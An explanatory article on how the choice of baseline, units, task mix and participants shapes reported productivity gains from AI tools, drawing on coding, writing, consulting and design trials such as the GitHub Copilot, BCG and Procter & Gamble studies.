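# Baselines in claims about AI productivity and capability gains

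## What an AI gain is measured against

An AI productivity gain is how much faster people work, or how much more or better work they produce, with an AI tool than they would have without it. Since 2022, economists, software researchers and AI companies have published widely differing estimates of such gains for programmers, writers, consultants, call-centre staff and scientists. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, finished a set exercise in 55.8% less time than programmers without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own software projects when allowed to use AI, mostly the Cursor code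 editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The worse result came from the newer AI, since the Copilot trial ran in May and June 2022 and the Cursor trial between February and June 2025, but the two trials also studied different people doing different work.

Researchers who study AI risk often call such a gain "uplift", but the word has several meanings, which Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) collect in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The policy institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. In its neutral sense, uplift is the change in human performance, positive or negative, that access to AI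 causes relative to a stated control condition.

Suppose a programmer finishes a job in an hour with an AI tool. The gain depends on how long the same person would have taken to do the same job that day without it. Nobody can observe that, because the job is already done. For this reason, the World Bank's *Handbook on Impact Evaluation* treats the evaluation of any programme as essentially a problem of missing data. Researchers substitute something they can observe, such as other people, other tasks, or the same people at an earlier date. This substitute is generally called a "baseline", although Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, reserve the word for the reference points that let readers compare studies.

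### Four choices that fix the baseline

Every study has a control group, meaning the people or tasks that do not get the AI tool under test. Researchers choose what that group may use (the control condition), which tasks they average over (the task mix), when and for how long they measure (the period), and whom they recruit (the people).

Even a control group "without AI" has some technology available. Peng's control group could search the internet and consult Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Becker's team banned generative AI in the control condition but let developers use search engines, some of which run partly on AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of this kind, and they described control groups that had basic internet search, other software, or human experts to consult.

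The size of an AI gain depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a memo takes an office worker 60 minutes by hand, 45 minutes with search and templates, 30 minutes with last year's AI model and 20 minutes with this year's. The time ratio in the table is the time with this year's model divided by the time with each alternative, so a ratio below 1 means this year's model is faster.

| Control condition | Minutes without this year's model | Time ratio | Time saved | Output per hour |
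|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 0.33 | 67% | 3 times |
| Search and templates | 45 | 0.44 | 56% | 2.25 times |
| Last year's model | 30 | 0.67 | 33% | 1.5 times |

All three gains are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A firm whose staff already use search and templates needs the 2.25 when deciding whether to allow AI. A firm deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs the 1.5. The 3 makes the best headline, but hardly any office still works the way its baseline assumes. Anyone who has all four times can convert between the gains by multiplication (60/45 × 45/30 × 30/20 = 3), but a reader who has only "three times faster" can't work out the other two.

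The memo is also a single task. Suppose the same worker spends half of an eight-hour day writing memos by hand and the other half in meetings that AI does not shorten. This year's model cuts the day's work from 480 minutes to 320, a gain of 1.5 times, compared with 3 times for the memos alone. Real estimates have the same weakness when they cover only the work people hand to AI. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the Becker trial, estimated time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The note's author believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower. People also change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster, so METR (2026) separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

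Period covers both the date of a study and its length. The date determines which model is tested and how well people can use it. One of Paskov's interviewees, at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice but possibly a good deal for the same person six months later. Length matters because a provider can change a model during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed the same named model refusing far more requests than before. Baselines also drift. If researchers compare each year's model with the previous year's, three yearly gains of 1.5 times each look modest but multiply to about 3.4 times. Another interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem.

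The gain also depends on who uses the model. If two people each need 20 minutes to write a memo with the model, the one who needs 60 minutes by hand becomes 3 times as fast, while the one who needs 30 becomes 1.5 times as fast. Peng's freelancers had six years of coding experience on average but had not seen the exercise before. Becker's developers had worked for an average of five years on the projects in the trial, so their unaided work was a much harder baseline to beat. Cost often determines whom researchers can recruit. One of Paskov's interviewees studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

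### Converting one unit into another

Researchers report gains as time saved, as speed, as productivity or as counts of finished work, and the same percentage means something different in each. The time ratio connects the first three:

- change in time = time ratio − 1
- output per hour, as a multiple of the baseline = 1 ÷ time ratio

In Peng's trial, participants who finished took an average of 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 without it. That is 55.8% less time, or about 2.26 times the output per hour, an increase of 126%. Yet Peng and colleagues also describe the result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, and this error affects their comparison with participants' own estimates. Participants guessed on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate of the 55.8%. If participants meant output per hour, their guess should be compared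 with 126%, and they underestimated the gain by much more.

Becker's team defines its effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus 1. A result of +19% means that work took 1.19 times as long with AI allowed, so output per hour was about 16% lower. The team calls these changes in time "speedup" and "slowdown", and acknowledges in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language because both words describe rates.

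As gains grow, small differences in time saved become large differences in output per hour. Halving the time doubles output per hour, but cutting it by 90% multiplies output by ten, and cutting it by 95% multiplies it by twenty. Margins of error widen in the same way. The 95% confidence interval in Peng's trial runs from 21% to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times the output per hour. Averaging speed gains across tasks can also mislead. Suppose AI cuts one hour-long task to 20 minutes and leaves another at an hour. The average of the two speed gains (3 times and 1 time) is 2 times, but the total time falls from 120 minutes to 80, a gain of 1.5 times. For a fixed list of work, the ratio of total times is the safer figure.

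Counts of completed tasks are harder to convert into time saved. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three company trials of Copilot from 2022 and 2023 and estimated that developers who used it completed 26.08% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a week. If developers spent the same hours on that work as before, and the pull requests stayed the same in size and quality, each one took 1 ÷ 1.26 of the old time, or about 21% less. Both conditions can fail. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers with AI may split the same work into more and smaller pieces, which raises the count with no gain. The count may also understate the time saved if programmers spend some of it elsewhere, and Cui and colleagues note that coding is only part of a developer's job. In a randomised Microsoft study of 7,137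 workers in 66 companies, described by the AI news site The Decoder, active users of the AI tool cut about two hours a week from email, but the researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks. A count of finished work could have missed that saving.

### Three ways to build a comparison

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random. They can randomise by person, as Peng's team did, by work group, or by task, as Becker's team did after the developers had listed the work they meant to do. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without the tool are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The main weakness is that a trial gives the effect of only one model on one group of people and one set of tasks at one moment, and repeating it for the next model means recruiting everyone again.

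Companies often have not run a trial, but they do know when each employee started using a tool. They can compare the change in early adopters' output with the change over the same weeks among people who had not yet started. If early adopters go from 10 finished tasks a week to 13, and the others go from 10 to 11, the estimated gain is 2 tasks a week. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the tool, according to the guide to evaluation methods from J-PAL, a research network known for its trials of anti-poverty programmes. That assumption may fail if early adopters are the keenest staff or the ones whose workload is about to jump.

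Cui and colleagues used both a comparison over time and random assignment at the same three companies. The comparison over time gave a 6.24% gain in pull requests, while random assignment gave 26.08%. The error went the other way at Accenture, the consulting firm, where the comparison over time gave 52.65% and random assignment gave 17.94%. The randomised estimates are imprecise, however. The 26.08% has a standard error of 10.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46% and barely includes 6.24%.

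In a before-and-after comparison, the researcher measures the same people before and after the tool arrives and credits the tool with the whole change. Companies like this method because it needs no second group, but without one it is weak evidence, since the change may also reflect new staff learning the job, managers altering targets, or a busy season ending. *Non-experimental Methods*, a World Bank slide deck by Uckat, lists before-and-after comparisons as problematic, along with plain comparisons of participants and non-participants.

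### Who is in the comparison, and who uses the tool

Selection distorts a comparison when its people or tasks are not a random sample of those the researchers want to describe. Studies of early adopters have this problem, and random assignment removes it only among the people and tasks that enter the trial. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Random assignment divided the remaining tasks fairly, but the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most were missing from both groups.

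Contamination occurs when members of the control group use the tested tool or a similar one. An interviewee of Paskov's contrasted AI with a clinical drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. When the tool helps, contamination shrinks the measured gain. In the memo example, if a quarter of the by-hand group secretly use this year's model, that group's average falls from 60 minutes to 50, and the measured gain falls from 3 times to 2.5 times. Researchers try to limit contamination by blocking sites, lending out restricted laptops or offering an amnesty at the end, so that they can drop the data of people who admit breaking the rule.

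People who are offered a tool may not use it. The effect of access is the average difference in outcomes between people who are offered the tool and people who aren't, whether or not they use it. The effect of use is the estimated difference for people who use the tool because of the offer. Researchers calculate it by dividing the effect of access by the difference in the share of each group that uses the tool. If 40% of one group take up an offer, nobody in the other group has the tool, and average output rises by 8%, the effect of use is 20%. This method is valid only if the offer doesn't affect the outcomes of people who ignore it.

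Cui and colleagues pooled data from Microsoft and Accenture for the months before the control groups got Copilot. They estimated that access to Copilot increased pull requests by 4.66% and that using it increased them by 20.16%, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. At Microsoft alone the estimates were 3.91% and 22.19%, which implies that in an average week only about 18% of the developers with access had adopted Copilot, although 44.2% had by the end. The headline figure of 26.08% is also an effect of use, but it comes from a longer run of data and gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in adoption. A manager who offers the tool and lets staff decide whether to use it should expect a gain closer to the effect of access at first, and a larger one as use spreads.

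Becker's 19% is also an effect of access to AI, but access varied by task instead of by person. Developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, so the figure compares tasks where AI was allowed with tasks where it was prohibited.

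## Writing and consulting tasks chosen by the experimenters

The developers in Becker's trial brought their own work. In the best-known early trials outside programming, as in Peng's coding exercise, the researchers set the tasks. When participants all do the same task, graders can compare their work directly, but the result also depends on how well the model available at the time does that task.

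### A writing trial with GPT-3.5

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report an online trial of ChatGPT that they ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023, when the chatbot used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old by 2026. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The recruits were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Noy and Zhang paid $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Pay averaged $17 an hour, compared with the $12 that is standard on Prolific. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to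 7 without knowing whether the writer had access to AI.

Noy and Zhang did not offer participants ChatGPT for the first piece of writing. Half of the participants then signed up for ChatGPT, read some guidance and were free to use it on the second piece. The other half, the control group, signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that both groups would spend similar time and patience on registration. Fewer than 5% of the control group went on to use Overleaf.

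The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second piece. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and its grades were 18% higher. Both differences measure the effect of access to ChatGPT rather than use of it. On the second piece, 80% of the ChatGPT group used the chatbot, but so did roughly 10% to 20% of the control group, so Noy and Zhang treat their main estimates as lower bounds on its effect for people who use it. Dividing the 11 minutes by the gap in use of 60 to 70 percentage points gives a saving of about 16 to 18 minutes from using ChatGPT.

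The gain in quality is less certain than the saving in time. Graders of the same piece agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44. Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each piece, so that differences in time spent could not explain differences in grades. In that group ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely grades vary), compared with 0.45 in the main groups, and the smaller figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

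Most people in the ChatGPT group did little beyond giving it the task. A third submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Noy and Zhang also had evaluators grade raw ChatGPT output, and participants who had used ChatGPT scored no higher. The 18% is therefore close to a direct comparison between GPT-3.5 and professionals writing alone.

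That comparison would probably have had a different result on other tasks. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which was ChatGPT's greatest strength. The tasks needed no knowledge of a particular company and no precise facts, and a short prompt could describe each of them in full. The researchers chose such tasks because anonymous online workers had to be able to do them quickly, and because checking every fact in an open-ended research assignment would have exceeded the budget for evaluators. They expected the direct gains in ordinary jobs to be somewhat lower.

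Their follow-up surveys are consistent with this. Two weeks later, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. Users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 during the trial. About a third of the non-users said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their own customers or products.

### Consulting tasks on both sides of GPT-4's ability

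Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) made the choice of task part of the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The study came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026. It covers 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, and tests GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it at the end of April 2023. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI does well, so two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it.

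The researchers built one set of tasks suited to GPT-4 and one unsuited to it. In the suitable set, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps, including listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers tested these tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 gave useful, high-quality answers to straightforward prompts.

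For the unsuitable task, the researchers wanted one that consultants did well and that GPT-4 could not solve from pasted instructions. They adapted a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews and gave it to the other 373 consultants. Participants received a spreadsheet of a company's figures, along with notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions, the spreadsheet and the notes, it reached the wrong conclusion. They adjusted and retested both sets of tasks several times before the trial began.

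Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. Of those given GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of having access to it is almost the same as the effect of using it.

On the suitable tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10, and scores averaged 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and prompting advice, gains of 30% and 34%. Consultants without AI completed 82% of the steps, and the two GPT-4 groups completed 91% and 93%. Consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last question about 25% sooner. That figure covers only the first 17 questions, and nobody could leave early because the researchers made the final question long enough to fill the remaining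 time.

The size of the quality gain depends on the grader as well as the task. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gains were only 17% and 19%, partly because it gave the control group an average of 7.1 out of 10. Design students with footwear experience scored the shoe ideas from the first question for creativity alone, and the gains were 12% and 14%. When three of these students graded all 18 answers, the gains were 36% and 39%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the control group's score and what the graders were asked.

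### The break-even cost of an error

On the unsuitable task, consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong. Such a result needs a price for errors before anyone can call it a gain or a loss. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the price at which the decision flips:

- break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Extra errors are the share of tasks that come out wrong with AI minus the share that come out wrong without it. The tool saves time overall only when dealing with an error later takes less time than the break-even figure.

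| Group | Correct | Minutes taken | Minutes saved | Extra errors per task | Break-even cost of an error | Minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | – | – | – | 44.6 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 6.8 | 0.139 | 49 minutes | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 and prompting advice | 60.0% | 26.2 | 11.5 | 0.245 | 47 minutes | 43.7 |

Redoing the case by hand takes about 38 minutes, so GPT-4 would have saved about as much time as it lost if someone had spotted every wrong answer immediately and without effort. If correcting a wrong answer took two hours, the group with prompting advice would have saved 11.5 minutes per case and lost 29.4, a net loss of about 18 minutes. A recommendation that leads a client to invest in the wrong brand could cost far more than two hours of work. All three groups produced correct answers at nearly the same rate, as the last column of the table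 shows, but that measure leaves out the harm done by wrong answers.

The break-even times are rough. For the group with GPT-4 alone, the 95% interval for extra errors runs from about 3.5 to 24 per hundred cases, which would put the break-even time between 28 minutes and more than three hours even if the time saving were exact. The time saving is also uncertain, since it falls from 6.8 minutes to 4.8 for this group when Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjust for how long each consultant took on the earlier task and for other differences. That adjustment lowers the group's break-even time to about 33 minutes, while the break-even time for the group with prompting advice barely changes, at 46 minutes.

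Errors may also have been harder to catch in the GPT-4 groups. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. The two GPT-4 groups scored 18% and 25% higher than the control group. Among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 also scored higher.

Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026) attributes the consultants' errors to over-reliance, because they tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. Lijo agrees that the pattern fits over-reliance. But consultants who judged GPT-4 accurately would also have checked little if a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them, and the published data cannot separate the two explanations. BCG did attach some stakes to performance. The weakest 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and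 the firm told supervisors which consultants finished in the top 20%. An experiment that varied those stakes, or told consultants how often GPT-4 failed on the case, could settle the question.

### What follows from choosing the tasks

The researchers gave half the consultants eighteen steps suited to GPT-4 and the other half one case unsuited to it. Because they chose both, neither the eighteen-to-one ratio nor the even split estimates how much real consulting work GPT-4 could help with. They list having only one unsuitable task as a limitation, but reply that even one such task can make the overall result worse if people rely too heavily on AI.

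A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the overall result depends on the missing proportion of unsuitable tasks. Suppose every task takes 37.7 minutes without AI. On suitable tasks, AI saves 25% of that, about 9 minutes, and adds no errors. On unsuitable tasks, it has the effect measured for the group with prompting advice, and each error wastes eight hours, so using AI loses about 106 minutes per task on average. A consultant who uses AI on everything then loses time overall once about 8% of tasks are unsuitable. If each error wastes only one hour, the average loss on an unsuitable task falls to about 3 minutes, and using AI on everything still saves time even if three-quarters of the tasks are unsuitable.

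Choosing tasks by how well a model does on them can also inflate the result if the same test is used both to choose the tasks and to measure performance. Lijo simulated tasks on which a model always had an 80% chance of success. A researcher runs the model ten times on each task and calls the task reliable if at least nine runs succeed. By luck alone, 38% of the tasks pass, and their measured success rate is 93%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the tasks in pretests and taking their results from the consultants' later work. However, outsiders cannot check the sorting against the team's preregistered plan, which did not describe the tasks in detail or mention a jagged frontier.

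### One person or a team of two as the baseline

Several of the same researchers ran a trial between May and July 2024, again with GPT-4, using real business problems from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), reports 776 participants, and the later journal version reports 791. Staff from research and development and from the commercial side spent a day devising new products, packaging or marketing for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and every pair had one person from each side. Outside experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

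The table gives the average quality of each group's proposals, in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI, and the chance that a proposal from that group ranked in the top tenth.

| Group | Average quality | Chance of a top-tenth proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | +0.245 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.373 | 7.7% |
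| Two people with AI | +0.392 | 15.0% |

For people working alone, AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 64% of people without it. For pairs, AI raised quality by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24). A company that normally gives such work to pairs, as Procter & Gamble does, has little evidence here that giving them AI improves the average proposal. It has better evidence that one person with AI can match a pair without it, which would halve the staff needed.

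The answer changes again if the company cares mainly about its best ideas. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth 15% of the time, about 2.6 times as often as individuals without AI. The gain for individuals with AI was small and could easily be due to chance. The advantage of pairs with AI over individuals with AI falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

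The researchers limited every group to five initial ideas, which removed any advantage AI might have had in producing more of them. They gave the AI groups an hour of training in prompting, so the gain applies to trained users. Proposals written with AI averaged roughly 900 words, against 380 for people working alone without AI. The experts did not know who had used AI, but the length may have given them a clue.

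### When newer models change which tasks are suitable

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the frontier is not fixed and that a new model can move any task to the suitable side. The 60.0% and 70.6% therefore describe consultants working with GPT-4 in 2023 and don't show how they would do on the same case with a 2026 model. The fewer errors a model adds, the more time each error must waste to cancel out the time saved. If a newer model still saved 11.5 minutes per case but added only one wrong answer per hundred cases, an error would have to waste 1,150 minutes, about 19 hours, to offset that saving. If a model adds no errors, it is worth using whenever it saves time.

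At that point checking becomes the main expense, and the most useful baseline may be the model working unchecked. In 2026 Lijo tested this with AI models as both drafter and reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted briefs containing revenue, profit and margin figures for three companies, using filings made after its training data were collected. It made no errors across 140 briefs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, checked every line of 20 of those drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. In a study that included the review, the AI workflow would have appeared slow, although the drafts were already right.

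Skipping the review is safe only if someone has measured the error rate. Lijo told the reviewer to count a full check as 27 minutes and an uncaught error as 600, so checking was worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The 140 clean briefs suggest that the rate was probably below 2.1%. In another part of the experiment, Lijo planted errors in 30% of drafts but told Sonnet that the rate was 3%. Sonnet then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Like the consultants, Sonnet worked faster and did worse work, but this result comes from one AI reviewer following the time values it was given and may not apply to people.

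Better tools have not made the choice of task unimportant, either. Becker's developers had newer models than the BCG consultants and still lost time, partly because a task counts as suitable only in comparison with what the person can do unaided. In a 2026 trial by the design software company Figma, the gain varied widely among three tasks in one short session. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but usually don't design them. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which turns written prompts into working designs, and the other half edited the designs by hand. The researchers chose the tasks with advice from professional designers:

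- Converting a social media screen to dark mode took about 11 minutes on average, and Figma Make produced no statistically reliable saving.
- Adding an item to a settings menu took about 10 minutes, and Figma Make cut the time by 27%.
- Creating a comment panel that opens on a click took about 26 minutes, and Figma Make cut the time by 32%.

If Stewart and colleagues had run only one of these tasks, they could have reported almost no gain or a gain of nearly a third, depending on the task. Across all three, the saving is 27% of total minutes but 20% when each task counts equally. Product managers saved about 23 minutes in total, or 35%, while designers saved 17% in one version of the analysis and 8% in another, and the 8% is not distinguishable from zero. Among designers, only the comment panel, the hardest of the three tasks, showed a clear saving.

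Stewart and colleagues all work for Figma, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. A larger concern is that they timed only finished tasks. Access to Figma Make raised the share of product managers who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points. Some of those extra finishers were probably slower workers who would have given up without the tool, and the control group's average time excludes such people. The measured time saving for product managers may therefore be too small, and it omits the benefit to people who could not have finished the task without the tool.

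## GitHub Copilot: from one set exercise to whole companies

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, launched Copilot in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool. By 2025 Copilot also included agents, which take a written request, edit several files and run the code themselves. Researchers have compared users of Copilot and its rivals with freelancers doing the same exercise, colleagues at the same company, similar programmers elsewhere, and firms that adopted later. The estimates range from 5% more pull requests to 741% more lines of code.

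### One exercise for 95 freelancers

Peng and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request as text and returns the right file or error code. Participants began from a part-built project with twelve automatic tests that they could see but not change. They were timed from when they opened the project until their code first passed all twelve tests, so breaks counted as working time. Participants who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and the pay fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes.

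The tests defined "finished" the same way for everyone, so nobody had to grade the code. But the 55.8% saving depends on a slow control group. The job advertisement suggested about an hour, but the people who finished without Copilot took 161 minutes on average. That is past the last pay step, so the slowest had no financial reason left to hurry. Four of them took more than 300 minutes, although Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them.

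Like the Figma trial, this one timed only people who finished, 35 in each group. They made up 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small number of finishers helps explain why the interval around the 55.8% is so wide. Five people in the Copilot group started without the tool because they had not completed the sign-up, which probably made the measured gain a little smaller than the gain from using it.

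Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one standard task rather than work on large shared projects, and did not examine code quality. They also consider what a 55.8% productivity gain would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical jobs, who earned $464.8 billion in 2021. That calculation applies the time saved on one exercise to everything those people do at work. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

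### Colleagues who had to wait

Ordinary work is a harder test of Copilot than a set exercise. Microsoft, Accenture and a large, anonymous electronics manufacturer each ran a trial to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and Cui and colleagues later analysed the data. Two of the six authors, Jaffe and Peng, worked at Microsoft. The last column of the table gives the effect of using Copilot, with its standard error in brackets.

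| Company | Developers | Trial | Who got Copilot | Extra pull requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | A random 50.4% | 27.38% (12.88) |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | A random 61.3% | 17.94% (18.72) |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Everyone, in random order | 54.03% (42.63) |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined figure of 26.08% is an average that gives more weight to the more precise trials. By the standard errors in the table, Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, even though the manufacturer supplied most of the developers. The 26% is therefore largely a Microsoft result for a Microsoft product. (Cui and colleagues give the total as 4,867 developers, but the three samples add up to 5,120.)

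The percentage gains are also relative to small baselines. Before the trial, Microsoft's control group averaged 0.86 pull requests per developer a week, so a 27% gain is about one extra every four weeks. Accenture's control group averaged 0.13, so an 18% gain is about one extra every 43 weeks. At all three companies, most developers submitted no pull requests in most weeks, so the estimates were imprecise even with thousands of participants.

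In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the people offered Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks. At first, only 0.5% of the control group had Copilot, because they worked on related products. But as AI coding tools became better known, people in the control group asked for access, and Microsoft ended the trial early in April 2023. By January 2024, 75.6% of the group with early access had used Copilot, and so had 64.0% of the control group.

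Accenture added training and asked managers to encourage use, and more than 60% of its Copilot group adopted the tool within two months. Its control group got access in December 2023, and 24.4% had used Copilot by April 2024, compared with 69.4% of the group that got access first. The manufacturer's trial had no lasting control group, because it compared teams invited early with teams that waited up to six weeks.

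For Microsoft's pull requests, Cui and colleagues divide the 3.91% effect of access by the gap in adoption to get a 22.19% effect of use. To reach the 27.38% in the table, they also include the weeks after the control group got access and give more weight to weeks with a wide gap in adoption, such as those of March 2023. If the gain varies over time, the weighted estimate reflects some months more than others. The weighting makes little difference for pull requests, but it matters for another measure at Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request. Access alone raised that share by 3.78%, dividing by the adoption gap gives 24.02%, and weighting the weeks lowers this to 9.88%.

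The 26% figure also excludes the 30% to 40% of developers across the three companies who never tried Copilot. Newer staff were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it. The control condition also changed during the Microsoft trial. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so from then on developers in both groups may have had a chatbot to help with code.

The estimated effect of Copilot varies by measure. The estimated 13.55% rise in commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work, is not distinguishable from zero. Developers compiled their code 38.38% more often with Copilot, which could mean more work or more trial and error. At Accenture, compiling rose by 92% and the share of successful attempts fell by 17%. Accenture also abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had used Copilot in that trial,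 and their estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests is very imprecise. Including that trial lowers the combined gain in pull requests from 26.08% to 21.34%.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the company result, a 26% gain in output, as roughly half of the 55% from the set exercise. But the 55% is time saved. Converted to output per hour, it is a gain of 126%, nearly five times the company result. Some of the difference comes from the baseline, since employees, unlike a freelancer racing to finish one program, spend only part of their time coding.

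### Similar programmers who did not adopt

Microsoft's trial lasted less than eight months before the control group demanded the tool. As AI spreads, a long trial with a clean control group becomes harder to run, and researchers turn to people who chose for themselves. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three generations of tools:

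- **Autocomplete:** Copilot as it was in 2022.
- **Interactive agents:** tools that work while the developer watches, such as Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code in 2025.
- **Autonomous agents:** tools that complete an assigned task alone and submit a pull request, such as Copilot's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex in 2025.

None of the three lists a Microsoft affiliation, but they used the company's confidential records of Copilot subscriptions and usage. Demirer also co-wrote both of the earlier Copilot studies, and Musolff co-wrote the one on company trials.

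Their comparison has four steps:

1. They date each adoption. For Copilot's autocomplete and agent mode they use Microsoft's records. For Claude Code they find the first time a developer saved the instruction file that the tool reads, and for Codex the first pull request with a Codex label.
2. They look for developers who never visibly adopted any of the tools but submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Someone who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025 gets a match who was active on 10 June 2024. For tools dated from Microsoft's records, the match needs a commit and a pull request in the same week.
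3. Among those candidates, they choose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks is closest to the adopter's.
4. They divide each person's weekly output by that person's own average over those 11 weeks, then subtract the match's result from the adopter's.

Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, which is 2.25 times the old level, and the match goes from 4 to 5, or 1.25 times. The estimated effect is the difference, a gain of 100%. Demirer and colleagues average these differences over all pairs, and their main figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

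The one-year gap is there because many people who appear not to use AI in 2025 may use it on private projects, and those who truly avoid it may be less active developers. But the comparison also attributes to the tool anything else that sped up similar developers between the two years, which could include better chatbots. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) instead compares projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not over the same period. It reports a large but temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity. Hidden AI use in the comparison projects could make the speed gain look too small.

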